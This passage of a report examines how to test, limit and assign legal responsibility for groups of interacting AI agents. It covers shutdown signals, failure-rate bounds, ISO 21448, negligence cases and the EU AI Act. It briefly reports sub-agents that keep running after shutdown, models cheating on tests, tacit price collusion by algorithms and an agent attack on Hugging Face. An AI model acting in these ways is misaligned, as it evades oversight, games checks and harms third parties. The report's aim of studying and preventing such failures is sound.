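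Shutting down a lead agent may not stop the whole group, because the sub-agents it created may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, and a fixed lifespan for each agent in case the signal fails. To make actions reversible, they recommend saving the state of long tasks at intervals and delaying transactions before they become final. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) still lists system-wide monitoring, interrupts that override individual agents, and rollback among the open research problems, so a company shouldn't assume that software it buys does these things reliably.

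A company can restore its own files, but it can't recall private data that another company has received. Actions that nobody can undo therefore need the tightest limits and human approval, even when nobody has a specific failure in mind. A limit protects only against harm that involves the thing it restricts, so a cap on spending won't stop agents from leaking data. Every limit also removes some of the speed or flexibility that made a group of agents attractive.

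### What clean test runs establish

Suppose a company runs its assembled system 120 times and sees no failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ N

If a group of agents completes 120 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 2.5%. A group that fails on average once in every 40 runs would still pass all 120 about 5% of the time. If the company then runs 1,000 such groups a day, the test can't rule out 25 failures a day. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If engineers find a failure and fix it, the count starts again from zero, because the repaired system is a different one.

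The bound holds only for the system and conditions in the test. Suppose failures come from pairs of agents, and a group of five, which has 10 pairs, fails in 1% of test runs. That group has a 30% chance of passing 120 runs in a row. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs and, if each pair is as risky as before, will fail in about 71% of runs.

Running time has a similar effect. If a test run lasts four hours and the risk stays at 1% for every four hours, even the group of five has an 84% chance of failing within a month. Some failures can't happen early. Starting from $134.97, the booksellers' loop takes bordeebook's price to about $713 in a week. A week-long trial that counts any price above $1,000 as a failure would end in a pass, but the price would exceed $1,000 two days later. Repeating the trial 120 times wouldn't help, because the formula needs independent runs and neither program involves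 chance, so every run would be identical.

The result also doesn't carry over to a group with different members. In Vaid's experiments, a visible cheat greatly increased cheating by some models and had no such effect on another. Gradient Institute goes further, saying that rewording an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively makes it a different agent. It suggests testing several wordings with the same meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

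To allow for the gap between a simulation and the real system, Gradient Institute proposes multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when testers trust the simulation less. This does not work if the simulation produced no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. It is better to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 120 clean runs that bound is about 2.5%, so a factor of 4 gives 10%, though the choice of 4 would still be a judgement.

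### Looking for rare failures

Simply running a system repeatedly is a slow way to find rare events. Blom and colleagues put mid-air collisions at about one per billion flight hours, so showing that a new system is at least that safe would take about three billion flight hours without a collision.

A tester can save time by causing problems deliberately. Suppose one run in 1,000 includes an agent that has gone wrong, and the tester wants to know whether the rest of the group can contain the damage. Planting such an agent in all 120 runs produces as many cases as 120,000 ordinary runs would on average. If the group contains the damage every time, the upper bound on the rate of harm by this route is 2.5% of 0.1%, or 1 in 40,000. Gradient Institute recommends deliberate disturbance of this kind rather than many repetitions under normal conditions. However, this method covers only the problems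 that somebody thought to plant, and calculating the bound also requires an estimate of how often they occur.

Blom and colleagues describe another method, which splits the lead-up to a rare accident into stages that always come before it. Two aircraft can't collide without first coming fairly close and then very close. If each of three stages follows the previous one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in a billion, but each stage is common enough to measure in a simulation. The estimate is unbiased only if the simulation meets certain mathematical conditions. Analysts also need to know which accident they are looking for, so the method suits failures of a kind they can foresee.

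Simulating the whole system can overturn a conclusion drawn from a diagram of its parts. In a case that Blom and colleagues take from Stroeve and colleagues, planners wanted aircraft to cross a runway that other aircraft were using for take-off, with an alarm to warn the controller of a conflict. The usual method, which lays out possible sequences of events as a tree, suggested that the alarm would greatly reduce the risk. Simulations with realistic variation in timing showed only a small benefit. In most cases where the alarm worked in time, a pilot had already seen the problem and begun to respond. When the pilots had missed it, the warning often came too late.

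The simulation could also be wrong. The same research group checks for this by listing the ways the model may differ from reality, estimating the size of each difference, and rerunning the model to see how much the risk changes. This takes far more work than applying a single safety factor, but it shows which assumptions matter.

Ready-made safety tests for AI agents are a poor substitute for any of this. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models through four such tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models consistently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tests covered different risks, so the rankings may differ because a model can be safer in one respect than in another. None of them was chosen to cover risks from interaction between agents.

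### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's sensors and software work as built but their design or specification falls short. For example, a driver-assistance system may misread an unusual scene although no part has failed. The bookseller loop was a similar problem, since both programs followed their rules exactly.

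The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | confirm by testing | change the design or restrict where and how people can use the function |
| **Unknown** | no harm results, but nobody has checked | search for these scenarios, and show that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low |

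Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They can't list the unknown unsafe scenarios, so they search for them by driving and simulating under varied conditions, then deal with the ones they find as known scenarios. The standard does not require them to prove that none are left. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as showing that the vehicle is safe in known scenarios and that further unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. ISO's 2022 edition of the standard also added a section on what to do once customers are using the function, because some scenarios will turn up only then.

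Testers can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. It is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's. If 1,000 runs have produced six kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance is about 0.6%. Like the 3/N bound, the estimate covers only the conditions that the testers sampled.

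The standard's sorting of scenarios into known and unknown also works well for groups of agents, because it treats foreseeability as depending on what the developers know. A scenario can become known without any change to the road. But new agents can change their environment faster than new vehicles change the road, and a list of known scenarios then goes out of date. The standard also leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which anyone who runs agents on the open internet has to consider.

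### What the Australian guidance recommends

Gradient Institute's 2025 report covers groups of agents that a single organisation controls. It recommends four stages of testing: simplified simulations, a realistic but isolated copy of the system, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage don't match those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before continuing. Gradient Institute warns that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear when people supervise less. Its main advice on prevention is to control what agents can do instead of what they think, much as a company sets spending limits for its staff.

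Reid and colleagues extend the advice to agents from different organisations. What a company can do depends on what rules its agents share with the others:

| | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations under agreed rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | assemble all the agents in an isolated copy | joint tests, if the rules require them | test against invented hostile agents |
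| Tracing a failure | one set of records | signed records that the parties can join up | many agents have no identity that anyone can check |
| Stopping it | the owner can stop everything | the platform can slow or pause activity | each owner can stop only its own agents |

A hypothetical purchase shows why the middle column is harder than the first. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Somebody could cancel the order if the buyer and seller belonged to the same organisation, but the seller is a separate company, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let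 the buyer cancel.

Some failures cannot be detected from inside any one organisation. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Each station's records would show only its own prices responding to the market, so only someone who could see the whole market could detect the pattern.

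Experiments and security demonstrations show that many of the failures can happen, and some have happened in public, as in the AI Village, but there is much less evidence about how well the remedies work. Reid and colleagues present the remedies as measures that could in principle help and leave organisations to choose among them. Gradient Institute acknowledged in 2025 that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies worry about their reputations, and a year later Reid and colleagues still called such data scarce. The companies they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so few had experience with controls for such connections.

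The gaps are larger across organisations. There is no permanent test site where competitors can enter their agents and share the results. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents. If a failure spreads through several platforms, no operator can halt it alone, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other organisations' business to try. Reid and colleagues leave these problems to governments, standards bodies and lawyers.

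### What negligence law means by foreseeable

A person is liable for negligence if they owed somebody a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that was not too remote. In English law, foreseeability matters at each of these steps. The test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so a defendant can't escape liability just by saying they didn't foresee the danger.

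A defendant can also be liable without being able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that the boy could recover damages. The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), where a cover slid into a bath of very hot liquid at a factory, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and injured a worker. Nobody had known that the cover's material would react this way. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and found the employer not liable.

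These judgments depend on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and so largely on how broadly the court describes that kind. If the judges in *Doughty* had asked about burns from hot liquid, as the Lords had asked about burns from a lamp, they might have reached the opposite result. When a company's agents cause damage, the injured party's lawyers will describe the event in general terms, while the company's lawyers will describe it in detail, because almost any event is unforeseeable if the description is detailed enough.

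Courts also try to avoid hindsight. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients paralysed in 1947 by a spinal anaesthetic, which had been contaminated by disinfectant seeping through invisible cracks in the glass containers. The Court of Appeal judged the hospital by the medical knowledge of 1947, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital would be negligent if it carried on in the same way after the danger became known. By the same reasoning, a runaway pricing loop was easier to excuse in April 2011 than it is now.

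### Does emergence strain the law?

The American law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that unforeseeable behaviour can make it hard to assign legal responsibility. People value some robots and programs because they find solutions that their makers did not anticipate. If such a system hurts somebody in a way that nobody could have foreseen, its makers may have been neither malicious nor careless, and the law may be unable to hold anyone responsible. Strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, doesn't fully solve the problem, because courts often use foreseeability to limit that too.

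Calo uses "emergent" for behaviour that people can't predict, so his argument doesn't apply to everything that interaction produces. A court would have little difficulty with the booksellers' loop, for example. Negligence law can also deal with many of the remaining cases. A company that can't predict which flaw its agents will exploit can still foresee that agents rewarded for passing a test may cheat, and *Hughes* suggests that this can be enough for liability. Calo's difficulty remains for cases like *Doughty*, where even the kind of accident was unknown.

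Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that the important questions are how people use a technology and how the law divides rights and duties among them, and that the law shouldn't start from the technology's supposedly essential features. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), he warned against imagining a little person inside the program who could take the blame. He compared the harm companies do with algorithms to nuisance, the branch of law that deals with smoke and noise. A factory may be liable for the smoke it sends over its neighbours even if it meant no harm, and Balkin would likewise stop companies from leaving the public to bear the harm their algorithms cause.

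Under Balkin's approach, courts don't have to determine what a program intended, and companies have a reason to look for dangers that a negligence claim might never cover. It works best when one company is clearly the source of the harm. If harm comes from the agents of five companies, each behaving reasonably, a court still has to divide the cost. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Better records don't solve the problem, because there may be no decisive step to find.

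### The EU AI Act

The strictest safety duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse to include uses outside the intended purpose that may result from interaction with other AI systems, so providers must also consider foreseeable interactions with other companies' agents.

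For risks that nobody could foresee at the start, the Act relies on monitoring. Providers must collect data after a system goes on sale and use it to update their assessment of the system's risks. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys. Many groups of agents will fall outside these duties, such as programs that price second-hand books, which are not high-risk under the Act.

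### Why "emergent" is not an excuse

A company that calls a failure emergent has at most explained how it arose. To be excused, the company has to show that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm. That depends on what its staff knew, what they could have found out, and how burdensome precautions would have been. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the useful questions are what people at OpenAI had learned from the wiki incident a few weeks earlier and why the company had switched off its monitoring. The answers would matter just as much if a single agent had carried out the attack.

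Even when the kind of failure was unknown, people chose how many agents to run, how fast to run them, what access to give them, and whether anyone could stop them. A court or regulator can judge those choices without asking whether anyone could have predicted the result. By the same standard, a company that tested the assembled system, limited it sensibly and stopped it quickly may have done all that anyone could reasonably expect, and calling the failure emergent shouldn't count against it.

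Organisations that run agents together can settle some questions of responsibility before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend naming in advance who is accountable for each agent and each control, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding one party to blame afterwards. Companies that share a marketplace can write this into its rules, along with who pays when no single agent is at fault. Companies whose agents interact on the open internet usually have no such agreement.
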